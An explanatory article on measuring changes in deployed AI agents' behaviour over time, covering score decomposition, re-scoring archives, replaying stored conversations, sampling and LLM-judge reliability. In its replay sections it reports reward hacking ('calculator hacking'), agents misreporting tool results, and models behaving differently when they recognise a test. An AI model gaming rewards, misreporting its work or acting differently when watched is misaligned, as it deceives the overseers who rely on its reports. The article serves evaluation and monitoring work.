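# Measuring how a deployed AI model's behaviour changes over time by re-scoring its past outputs

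## Why scores taken at different times cannot simply be compared

Companies that offer AI systems to the public want to know whether those systems behave better or worse than they did some months ago. They usually have a sample of a system's outputs graded every week or two and plot the average score. The average can change even if the system doesn't, because its users, their tasks and the graders change. One remedy is to keep the past outputs and grade them again together with new ones, under the same conditions.

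Many of these systems are agents, which consist of a language model and the software around it. The software passes the model its instructions, runs the tools it calls (such as a search engine or a booking system) and feeds back the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an evaluation of an agent tests the model and the software together, so rewriting an instruction can change the agent even if the model stays the same. An agent's output is what it produces in one case, which may be a single answer, a conversation, or a transcript (the full record of a task, with every tool call and intermediate result). An archive is the set of outputs a company stores, with their dates, prompts, model versions and settings.

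Human grading is slow and expensive, so developers often use a judge, a second language model that scores outputs against a rubric (a written list of what to look for). Anthropic's sample rubric for a refund agent includes criteria such as whether the agent showed empathy for the customer's frustration and whether it based its response on the policy it had looked up. A judge can give the same output different scores on different runs, and developers can learn how accurate it is only by comparing its scores with those of human graders. A judge version is one fixed combination of weights (the numbers set by training), prompt and settings, and changing any of these creates a new version.

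### The four parts of a change in score

Suppose a customer-service agent averages 90 points on easy questions and 60 on hard ones in March, when a fifth of the questions are hard. Its mean score is 84. By June it still averages 90 on easy questions and has improved to 80 on hard ones, but hard questions now make up two fifths of the traffic. Its mean would be 86 under the March judge, but a new judge scores every answer five points lower. The recorded mean is therefore 81, three points lower than in March, even though the agent has improved.

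Four terms account for any such movement:

observed change in mean score = behaviour change + mix change + judge change + noise

To define them, write M(agent, cases, judge) for the mean score that a judge version would give to an agent on a mix of cases if the number of outputs were unlimited. Replacing March by June one argument at a time gives the first three terms:

- behaviour change = M(June, March, March) − M(March, March, March) = 88 − 84 = +4
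- mix change = M(June, June, March) − M(June, March, March) = 86 − 88 = −2
- judge change = M(June, June, June) − M(June, June, March) = 81 − 86 = −5

The intermediate values cancel and the sum is −3. Noise is the difference between the measured means and M. It arises because each batch holds a limited number of outputs, and because the agent's answers to the same question vary, as do the judge's scores.

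The size of each term depends on whether the cases or the agent is changed first. Changing the cases first gives a mix change of −6 and a behaviour change of +8. Both splits are correct, because the agent improved by four points on the questions customers asked in March and by eight on those they asked in June. A figure for behaviour change therefore means little unless the reader knows which cases it refers to.

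A similar cancellation happened with a real agent. In a preliminary working paper, *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied a voice-and-video agent that conducts job interviews for the recruiting firm micro1. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches between March and August 2026. One reviewer scored recordings in every batch. A second joined on 21 May, took roughly half of each batch from then on, and scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than his colleague on the same batches. In the batch of 10 August he scored 112 of 260 recordings, or 43%, which by itself lowers the batch mean by about 0.34 standard deviations. After adjusting for the reviewers, the researchers found that the agent's score had risen by 0.48 since 9 May. The raw average had risen by only 0.13, and over the whole period the raw trend was practically flat.

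These graders were people, but the same arithmetic applies to models, as Zhang and Esposito note when they write that "a judge version is a rater". Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, likewise start from the observation that replacing the judge can change a score even when the responses stay the same.

Zhang and Esposito's adjustment does not account for changes in the mix of interviews. They model a batch mean as the state of the agent plus a reviewer term plus noise, and assume that interviews in different batches are comparable. The firm's job records give some reason to doubt this assumption. Software and engineering roles rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and referrals supplied 79% of applicants to April's postings but 44% of applicants to August's. Zhang and Esposito reply that the scores improved mainly on the parts of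 the rubric that engineers had worked on, a pattern that a change in the candidates would be unlikely to produce. That seems a fair argument for some real improvement, though it doesn't show how much of the 0.48 is due to the agent.

Sampling noise was not negligible either, because the batch means had a standard deviation of only 0.20. Scores varied between interviews with a standard deviation of 0.89, so a batch mean had a sampling error of about 0.11 for the smallest complete batch (68 recordings) and about 0.05 for the largest (335).

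### Live scores, re-scoring and replay

The ways of comparing two periods differ in which of these terms they hold fixed. Noise remains in all of them.

| Design | Behaviour | Mix | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live scores | free | free | free |
| Re-scoring an archive with one judge version | free | free | fixed |
| Replay, scored with one judge version | free | fixed | fixed |

A live score is the score that the judge in use at the time gives an output soon after the agent produces it. Live scores require no extra scoring, and a live grader can check things that later disappear, such as the state of a database. But a series of live scores is the weakest evidence of how the agent's behaviour has changed, because the judge or anything else that affects the scores may have changed too.

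Re-scoring means having a single judge version grade stored outputs from both periods. The judge change is then zero, provided the version really is the same. Checking this takes some care when a vendor hosts the judge because, as Zhang and Esposito note about the models behind the interviewing agent, a vendor can update a model without changing its name. Grading everything in one session is safer than reusing last spring's scores from a judge with the same name.

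Even when a fixed judge re-scores all the outputs, a difference in scores can reflect changes in both the agent's behaviour and the mix of cases. Separating the two requires comparing similar cases. The judge's own errors also remain. Yang and colleagues found that stronger judges still show verbosity bias, a tendency to let the length of an answer affect the verdict. If the newer agent writes longer answers, such a judge may score them differently even when their quality is the same.

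Replay deals with the mix directly by giving a stored prompt, or the first part of a stored conversation, to another model version and scoring the new output. The most detailed account is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used replay to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. They sampled conversations from a recent deployment, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next response. A model with a fixed grading prompt labelled the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after the release the same grader labelled real traffic.

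The forecasts tracked the real rates fairly well overall, but one was far too low. Replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would show 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns of what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking (exploiting the way training rewards a model instead of doing the task as intended). The real rate was 35.2. To find out why forecasts missed, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. A faithful simulation would have reproduced the production rates, but this one did not, and the mismatch accounted for the largest errors. The simulated environment differed from the real one, for instance in how tools responded.

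The same experiment comes close to measuring the mix term. The researchers compared GPT-5.4's rates on conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment with its rates on conversations from its own. The model, environment and graders were identical, and the rates differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most. That is small compared with the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking, but it matters when interpreting trends in rare behaviours, because a different set of conversations may be enough to double or halve the rate between two successive releases.

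Replay shows only what a model would do next in a conversation that another model has shaped. The recorded conversation can't be used beyond that point, because the real user's next message answered a different response. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement. Old prompts also become less representative as people's uses of AI shift, which matters because a model's behaviour depends on context. OpenAI raised this concern when it replayed roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. The WildChat forecasts were still informative, though weaker than those from private traffic.

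### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early attempt to measure such changes, gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. Because the questions were identical and the answers were graded mostly by simple rules, neither the mix of questions nor the grading could explain a difference. Noise could not explain much of it either. On a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June, whereas repeating the survey on the same version changed 2.8% for March and 7.0% for June.

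In the result that made news, GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of the prime numbers it was given in March and 2.4% in June. It also seemed to have become much worse at writing code. The researchers submitted its unedited answers to 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, and the share that the site accepted fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

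Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, disputed that conclusion. In the code test, the June version had started adding formatting marks to its programs for display in a chat window. LeetCode rejects any answer with these marks, and the study had not checked whether the programs themselves were correct. In the number test, all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answers "prime" would score 100% without doing any arithmetic. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes and with no factor below 30. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, while the June version called nearly all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. In their view, none of the versions was really testing for factors, and only their default guesses had changed.

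Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capability, which is what it can do under some suitable prompt, from its behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. In an October 2023 talk, they said they had found no evidence that the model had lost capability, but that its behaviour had changed on certain prompts (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023).

A later version of the study added both missing checks. With the extra text stripped away, the share of GPT-4's programs that passed LeetCode's tests rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, so the apparent collapse had hidden an improvement. The June version had still ignored the prompt's instruction to return only code. On a set with both primes and composites, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. This drop is much smaller than the original 95 points, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that all the versions were equally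 bad. The choice of composites probably explains the discrepancy. The revised set included numbers such as 16450, which the March version recognised as composite from its last digit, and Narayanan and Kapoor had deliberately excluded such numbers.

In another test in the revised paper, GPT-4 had to count the "happy" numbers in a given range (a number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1). Without a request to reason step by step, it got 27% right in March and 32% in June. With the request, it got 83.6% right in March and 35.2% in June. By then its typical answer had shrunk from about 2,000 characters to about 10, and it no longer worked through the steps when asked to. As Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged, this was a real loss for anyone whose product relied on that prompt, even if another prompt might have recovered the skill.

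GPT-4's behaviour on those questions did change between March and June, so the comparison was sound. But people misread what the score measured. The test set contained only primes, so "accuracy" was just how often GPT-4 said a number was prime. Keeping the cases and grading fixed does not prevent this mistake. Anthropic now advises developers to test both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not.

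### What re-scoring cannot recover

The corrected code result came from re-scoring the same programs after changing only the treatment of the text around them. Re-scoring requires saved outputs, and archives are seldom complete. OpenAI's replay study used conversations only from users who allow their data to be used for model improvement, and it excluded temporary chats, business accounts and anything with a file attached. Its rates therefore describe only the remaining traffic, and re-scoring the archive cannot show whether the excluded conversations went differently.

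Other facts never appear in the output. In Anthropic's example, an agent tells the customer at the end of a transcript that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A judge that sees only the transcript will score the agent's claim, and by the time of a re-score the database may no longer show whether the booking was made. Similarly, micro1's interview recordings contained no information about the candidate's device or network, so a poor connection could look like a fault in the agent.

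An archive also cannot show what the old agent would have done with today's cases. That requires running the old agent, but according to Narayanan and Kapoor, in 2023 OpenAI kept its dated model versions available for only a few months.

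## Which outputs to keep, sample and compare

A developer makes many of the choices that limit a later comparison when it sets up its logging, long before anyone plans a re-score.

### What to store with each output

A judge can assess an output fairly only if it has the same information the agent had. That includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the earlier turns of the conversation, any documents the software retrieved, and the result of every tool call. For example, if an agent quotes the wrong price for a flight, a judge without the tool results can't tell whether the agent misread the search results or the search returned the wrong price.

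The steps an agent takes matter as well as its answer. Vo, Doshi and Sheinin (2026), in *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills*, tested an agent that divides a company's revenue and computing costs among its software applications. They logged each run's inputs and every tool call, with its arguments, return value and position in the sequence. The final figures were correct in 175 of 240 runs, but automatic checks found other deviations in 162 of those 175, such as a skipped step or a call that covered the wrong servers. These deviations may not all be serious, but an archive of only the final figures would show no change if the agent began to skip steps and still reached the right totals.

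A reasonably complete record contains the following:

| Stored with each output | Purpose |
|---|---|
| System prompt, earlier turns, retrieved documents | Lets the judge see what the agent had to go on |
| Every tool call, with arguments, result and order | Shows how the agent reached its answer, and makes a later replay possible |
| The result of any outside check made at the time | Preserves facts such as whether a booking existed |
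| Model name, dated version, and any configuration code the vendor returns | Helps to date changes in the model |
| Settings, tool versions and the version of the surrounding software | Separates changes in the model from changes around it |
| Date, region and type of account | Vendors may serve different versions to different users |
| Type of task, language and other facts known before the agent starts | Allows an adjustment for the mix of cases |
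| The score of each single output, with the judge version | Allows a comparison case by case |

### Why a model's name does not identify the model

A vendor can update a model without changing its name because the name refers to a service with many parts. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists the weights, system prompts, retrieval, misuse filters, settings, serving software and hardware among these parts. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so an archive that recorded only the name would mix outputs from before, during and after the episode.

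Dated model names are better, but they don't guarantee a fixed configuration. OpenAI's API can return a code called the system fingerprint with each response. Ristea and Mavroudis analysed 69,600 observations of this code under six model names over two months. They found that none of the names, including the dated ones, referred to a configuration stable enough to serve as a reliable reference. A change in the serving software could also produce a new code, so a new code doesn't necessarily mean that the model's behaviour has changed.

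A more direct test uses the probabilities the model assigns to possible words. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent services the single letter "x" and requested one token (a word or piece of a word) in reply. Some services also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers averaged them over repeated calls in each of two periods and measured the distance between the averages. They then shuffled the calls between the periods at random many times. If very few shuffles produced a distance as large as the original one, the service had probably changed.

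The test could detect a single step of extra training when the researchers altered open models themselves. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Chauvin and colleagues also checked 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They found likely changes at several providers, including nine across Fireworks' 14 endpoints and two across Azure's four. The test cannot identify the cause of a change or show whether users would notice it. It also works only where log probabilities are available, as they were for 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Where it works, a developer could file the results with the archive and avoid pooling outputs from before and after a detected change.

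### Drawing a sample for each period

Few developers can grade every output, so they grade a batch, which is a sample of the outputs from one period. They first have to decide what counts as one case. In OpenAI's replay study, Williams and colleagues sampled uniformly from users' turns. A conversation with forty turns therefore contributes, on average, twenty times as many cases as one with two, and the result is a rate per turn. A company that wants to know how many customers had a bad experience should sample customers or conversations instead. Whatever the unit, the company should keep it the same in every period, choose cases at random from a full list of eligible ones, and record how many were eligible and how many it could not grade.

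Convenience samples are a poor substitute for uniform samples. OpenAI has a set of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave, and Williams and colleagues checked whether results on it moved in the same direction as the real rates of prohibited content. In 13 comparisons between successive models, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Results on the selected prompts moved in the right direction in seven of these comparisons, whereas results from replaying uniformly sampled prompts did so in 12. A sample of user complaints would probably have a similar defect.

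The choice of dates matters too, because rates can vary while a single model is in use. The same researchers compared weekly rates of misbehaviour and found that the median variation within one model's deployment was greater than the median change from one model to the next, although the largest changes occurred between models. Updates to the system prompt and other adjustments explain an unknown part of this variation. A sample from a single week can therefore misrepresent a model, so it is safer to spread the sample over several complete weeks. The sampling periods for different models should also match. OpenAI's sample for GPT-5 covered three months from the day of release, while its sample for GPT-5.4 covered two weeks in March 2026, so the two differ in season and in how long people had been using the model.

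A few hundred outputs may be enough to estimate an ordinary success rate. At a rate of 82%, a random batch of 400 has a standard error of √(0.82 × 0.18 / 400), or about 1.9 percentage points. The error is larger if a few users supply most of the batch, since one person's requests tend to resemble each other.

Detecting rare misbehaviour requires far larger batches. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) calculate that 100,000 outputs give a 95% chance of catching at least one instance of a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003%. A single instance is not enough to establish a trend. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its replay experiments were unreliable for behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

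Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling for such cases, which means sampling more heavily from outputs likely to contain the behaviour and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose a filter flags 500 of 100,000 outputs. A developer could grade all 500 and a random 1,000 of the rest, then count each of those 1,000 as 99.5 outputs. The estimate stays unbiased even if the filter is poor, but each case found among the 1,000 adds 99.5 to the estimated total, so a single one can change it a lot.

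### What drops out of the archive

Users delete conversations, and companies delete old logs to save money or comply with privacy rules. By the time of a re-score, the older batch has usually lost more conversations than the newer one. In a hypothetical month with 1,000 conversations, 820 went well. If users later delete 5% of the good conversations and 20% of the bad ones, 779 good and 144 bad ones remain. The archive's success rate is now 84.4% instead of 82%, so an agent that hasn't changed will seem to have become worse since that month.

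Counting the deletions at least shows how large this error could be. In the example, 77 conversations are missing, so the true rate must lie between 77.9%, if they all went badly, and 85.6%, if they all went well. Drawing and freezing each batch soon after its period ends would avoid most of the problem, if the law and the company's promises to users allow it. Otherwise, the company can wait the same length of time after each period before sampling it.

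Privacy rules also determine whose conversations enter the archive, as the exclusions in OpenAI's replay study illustrate. Williams and colleagues note that a privacy update can change which data are available, so the archived conversations may change even if the users stay the same. Redaction can also affect the comparison. If a filter blanks out addresses, a judge can't check whether the agent sent the parcel to the right one, and a stricter filter introduced in May would make June's outputs look different from April's. Applying the latest filter to all the batches before scoring removes that difference.

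WildChat, a public collection of chats, shows how an unrepresentative archive can distort results. Its contributors received free access to ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to have their conversations released. In Sheahan and Carroll's sample from it, about 67% of the conversations had at most two user turns, and 3% contained only a greeting. They replayed the sample with recent OpenAI models and compared the results with real traffic. The replay's errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work, such as misreporting what a tool had returned, than for the rest. The age of the chats and the way they were collected may both have contributed, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

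Incomplete logs cause a subtler bias. Logging software may cut off records above a certain length, and long records often come from hard tasks. Leaving out truncated records makes the agent look better than it was, while keeping them may lead a judge to mark the agent down because the ending is missing. A developer should flag truncated records, report their share in each period, and apply the same length limit throughout.

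### Adjusting for a change in the mix

Even a perfect sample from a complete archive reflects the tasks that people happened to bring in that period. The mix moved within months in Zhang and Esposito's study of the interviewing agent, for example. Direct standardisation, which demographers use to compare death rates between populations of different ages, can remove the part of such a change that falls between recorded types of task. The analyst takes the later period's success rate for each type and averages these rates using the earlier period's shares:

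standardised rate = Σ (share of type *k* in month 1) × (success rate on type *k* in month 6)

In the following invented example, the agent improves on both types of task and its overall success rate still falls.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 80% of tasks, 90% success | 20% of tasks, 50% success | 82% |
| Month 6 | 50% of tasks, 92% success | 50% of tasks, 55% success | 73.5% |
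| Month 6 at month 1's mix | 80% of tasks, 92% success | 20% of tasks, 55% success | 84.6% |

The raw rate drops by 8.5 points. At month 1's mix it rises by 2.6 points, which is the behaviour change, and the remaining −11.1 points are the mix change. If an analyst used month 6's mix instead, the earlier agent's calculated score would be 70% and the improvement would be 3.5 points.

Whether the 2.6-point improvement is more than noise depends on how many outputs of each type were sampled. The variance of a standardised rate is the sum of *w*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* over the types, where *w* is a type's weight, *p* its success rate and *n* the number of outputs of that type sampled. With 200 randomly drawn outputs a month in the example's proportions, the difference between the two months has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the improvement could easily be chance. With 2,000 a month, the standard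 error is about 1.1 points. The standard error can also be large when a heavily weighted type has become scarce. If only 10 of month 6's sampled outputs were easy tasks, which have a weight of 80%, those tasks alone would contribute a standard error of nearly seven points.

Reweighting cannot handle task types that appear in only one period. If customers began asking the agent to read contracts in month 4, there is no earlier success rate to compare with, and those tasks have zero weight in month 1's mix. The honest approach is to report the standardised rate for the task types both periods share, and to report separately how well the agent does on the new ones and their share of traffic.

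Unrecorded differences in difficulty are harder to notice. Suppose the hard tasks in the example are of two kinds that nobody distinguished, and the agent succeeds on 70% of one and 30% of the other in both months. If the two kinds were equally common in month 1, the success rate on hard tasks was 50%. If the easier kind grew to 62.5% of hard tasks by month 6, the rate would be 55%, even though the agent had not improved. Dividing tasks into finer categories helps, but leaves fewer outputs in each.

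The categories must also describe the task as it was before the agent started work on it. If an analyst classifies tasks as hard because their transcripts are long, a better agent may finish difficult tasks quickly, which would move them into the easy group and distort the comparison. The agent can also affect the mix of tasks. People who find that it has improved may start to give it harder work, and the lower raw success rate is then partly due to the improvement.

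### Asking the same questions repeatedly

Investigators who choose the prompts themselves can keep the mix constant from the start. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in August, Metaxa and Engler (2026) propose that independent researchers put a wide range of political questions to many models every day or week and keep all the answers. Their main argument is that the answers can't be collected later. If nobody asked a chatbot about a voter's eligibility last year, for example, nobody can find out now what it would have said. They recommend 15 to 25 repeats of each prompt because a model's answers to the same question vary.

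An existing system, AI Watchman, illustrates how this works. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues and fixed the version of each page so that later edits could not affect the results. About every two weeks, the system asks models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat each page, and records whether they refuse. It recorded a substantial rise in GPT-4.1's refusals of Israel-related text in August 2025, and in September GPT-5 began to refuse text about abortion medication. OpenAI had announced neither change. Metaxa and Engler, who present the system as a first step towards their proposal, say that the GPT-5 change disappeared a week later and that such observations cannot establish a cause.

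The changes themselves call for some caution because refusals are rare (1.2% to 3.9% of all requests, depending on the model) and each issue has few pages. AI Watchman's listing for criminal justice showed one refusal by GPT-5 among 40 responses, so a second would have doubled the rate. Repeats would help, but twenty repeats of every page would take more than 62,000 requests per model in each round.

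The measuring procedure also changed over time. GPT-4.1 had often refused on the grounds that a text was too long, and from 15 August 2025 the system retried such cases with only the first 19,000 characters. The researchers identify most refusals using a list of phrases compiled from each model's first round, so a model that later words its refusals differently could seem to refuse less often.

Researchers can also use fixed questions to compare successive releases. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three generations of each of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They gave all 12 models the same 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety, with three versions of the prompt, for a total of 180 evaluations. From one generation to the next, a line's score on a test rose or fell by an average of 8.00 percentage points.

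To estimate how much scores might move by chance, the researchers simulated them on the assumption that all three generations had the same underlying success rate. The simulated scores moved by 2.22 points on average. Of the real movements, 47.5% were declines. Qwen's truthfulness score, for instance, rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%. The models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and four of the five tests differed from their standard form. Even so, the audit is a good reason to retest each release instead of reusing an old score.

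Fan and colleagues stored only the totals for each evaluation, which limits further analysis. For example, a model might answer 120 of 200 questions correctly and its successor 128. If the successor gained eight correct answers and lost none, the four-point improvement has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If it gained 48 and lost 40, the standard error is about 4.7 points and the improvement may well be luck. Distinguishing these cases requires the individual answers, because the totals are the same in both.

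Fixed questions give a cleaner comparison than re-scoring real outputs, and outsiders can use them without access to private conversations. However, they measure behaviour only on the chosen questions, so they do not show how often users encounter a problem. Queries sent through a programming interface also leave out what a chatbot has remembered about a particular person. If the questions are published, they may end up in the training data of later models, which would then do better on them than on other questions.

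### Replaying stored conversations

Replay avoids some of these drawbacks because the prompts come from real users, and unlike re-scoring, it can detect a change before release. But comparing replayed responses with stored ones can be very misleading, because the replay environment differs from the real one. The real rate of calculator hacking under GPT-5.2 was 11.0 cases per 100,000 turns, and the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7. Comparing the two would have suggested a roughly sixfold drop, but the real rate tripled. Replaying both models in the same environment is safer because errors common to both may partly cancel, but the old model must still be available.

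Replay also seems better at catching large changes than at measuring small ones. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with a naive baseline, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was under GPT-5.2. Replay was no better than the baseline on average across all 20 kinds, but it came closer for eight of the 11 whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

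Replayed conversations look clearly more natural than most constructed tests. A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it behaves with users, so a measured improvement could mean only that the model has become better at spotting tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work as real use or evaluation. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional evaluations as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. However, the replayed conversations came from GPT-5.2's own deployment, so this result does not show whether a model would notice that a different model had written the earlier turns.

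Agents that use tools are the hardest to replay. A new agent may make a call whose result isn't in the archive, and letting it act on live systems could do damage. The researchers had another language model simulate the tool results for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They then showed a third model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. At first it chose the simulated one in 11.6% of cases. The share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original transcript, the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. The first three must come from stored records, and the researchers could use only sessions for which they had the full state of the code.

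## How much a judge's score varies on the same output

A judge may give the same output a 7 today and an 8 tomorrow, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, a model should always take the most likely word. Repeat reliability is how closely the scores agree when one judge version scores the same output several times.

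For numerical scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between outputs, as opposed to differences between repeated scores of one output:

ICC = between-output variance / (between-output variance + within-output variance)

Suppose the outputs' long-run average scores have a variance of 3, and repeated scores of a single output vary around its average with a variance of 1. The ICC is then 0.75. If repeated scores always agreed, it would be 1.

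For labels such as "correct" and "incorrect", researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, explain why agreement needs to be corrected for chance. If one label applies to 95% of cases, two raters who assign labels at random in that proportion will agree 90.5% of the time. A judge that looks for rare misbehaviour can therefore seem almost perfectly consistent even if it rarely flags the same outputs twice.

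### Results from repeated scoring

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three judges with downloadable weights three times each, using the same prompts and settings. When the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with a news article, alpha ranged from 0.33 for Llama 3.1 to 0.79 for Qwen 3. Alpha was lower for all three when they compared two chatbots' conversations and chose the better one or declared a tie. Even Qwen 3, the steadiest, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of these comparisons.

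Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, used many more repeats on fewer outputs. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per answer, on a scale from 1 to 10. Their ICCs were 0.58 and 0.77, which imply that noise made up 42% and 23% of the variance in their scores. In a separate calculation, Yagubyan found that 44.7% of the variance lay within questions and the rest between them. The 44.7% is higher than either judge's noise, probably because the calculation pools the two judges and so counts their disagreements as noise.

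Two other papers report much steadier judges in checks of their own methods. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied how training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave more widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the models' sentence completions for alignment from 0 to 10. When it scored 100 of them three times at temperature 0, the ICC was 0.977, and it gave 94% of them the same score every time. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) audited a common way of choosing between customer-service agents, in which a language model plays the customer and a judge scores the conversation. Re-scoring 48 transcripts three times gave an ICC of 0.87.

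| Study | Judge | Material and scale | Temperature | Scores per output | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 (distilled), Qwen 3 | Summaries, two labels | Random sampling on | 3 | Alpha 0.33, 0.63, 0.79 |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | The same three | Pairs of conversations, three verdicts | Random sampling on | 3 | Alpha 0.27, 0.51, 0.56 |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini | Answers, 1–10 | 1.0 | 50 | ICC 0.58, 0.77 |
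| Bodhwani and colleagues | A GAUGE judge | Agent transcripts, 1–7 | 0.7 | 3 | ICC 0.87 |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Sentence completions, 0–10 | 0 | 3 | ICC 0.98 |

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in judge, task, scale and temperature, so comparing them can't show how much each contributes to the variation in scores. Comparisons within a single study are more informative. Haldar and Hockenmaier's results show that both the judge and the task matter. Alpha for the same summaries was more than twice as high with Qwen 3 as with Llama 3.1, and Qwen 3's alpha was more than 0.2 lower on the conversations than on the summaries.

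Yagubyan tested the effect of temperature by asking the judges which of two answers was better. At temperature 1, an average of 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority verdict on the same question. Lowering the temperature to 0 reduced this rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The variation that remains at temperature 0 probably comes from the provider's computers, which can round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group requests.

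The ICC also depends heavily on which outputs the researchers choose. Yagubyan deliberately used pairs of good answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so the outputs differed little in quality. Schreiber and Goldstein drew about a third of their completions from each of the low, middle and high parts of the scale. In Yagubyan's calculation, the within-question variance was 0.36 and the between-question variance was about 0.44, which gives a ratio of 0.55. With the same noise, outputs whose average scores had a standard deviation of three points would give an ICC of 9/(9 + 0.36), or 0.96.

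A high ICC on a varied test set is therefore weak evidence that a judge can rank the outputs in an ordinary archive, where most may be fairly good. A developer should measure the ICC on a random sample of its own outputs and report both the ICC and the within-output standard deviation. Scoring each sampled output twice is enough for a rough estimate, because half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates the within-output variance.

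Conclusions about closely matched agents can change between runs of the same judge, even when its ICC is respectable. Bodhwani and colleagues ran a GPT judge five times and compared the resulting rankings of agents. The correlation between rankings averaged 0.74 and fell as low as 0.52.

### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

Repeat reliability measures a judge's agreement with itself, so a judge that always makes the same mistake gets a perfect score. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average ratings of nine people, who agreed closely with one another. LLaMA, the more consistent judge, scored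 the answers 23 points too high on average, compared with 10 points for Qwen. All the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, so the errors may not be the same size for modern agents.

Schreiber and Goldstein also had GPT-4.1-mini score the same 100 completions. Its scores differed from those of Claude Haiku 4.5, their very consistent judge, by an average of 2.27 points out of 10, so at least one of the judges must have been far off on many completions.

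A low temperature can hide errors in a judge's verdicts. At temperature 0, a judge may repeat a borderline verdict every time, even though a trivial change to its prompt would reverse it. Yagubyan wrote two versions of a prompt with the same meaning and compared the majority verdicts of two judges on ten questions. The verdict changed in five of 20 cases. Those trials used the default temperature, but they suggest that a verdict that repeats at temperature 0 may still depend on the prompt's exact wording.

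Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that turning off random sampling makes a judge less accurate, but their figures support this only weakly. Accuracy on the summaries was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points lower without sampling than in an average single run with it, and for each judge the drop was no larger than the standard deviation between runs. Taking the majority of three sampled verdicts had a clearer benefit, with accuracy 1.4 to 3.0 points higher than in a single run without sampling. A developer who needs the best possible verdict on each output may therefore do better by combining several sampled scores than by using one fixed score.

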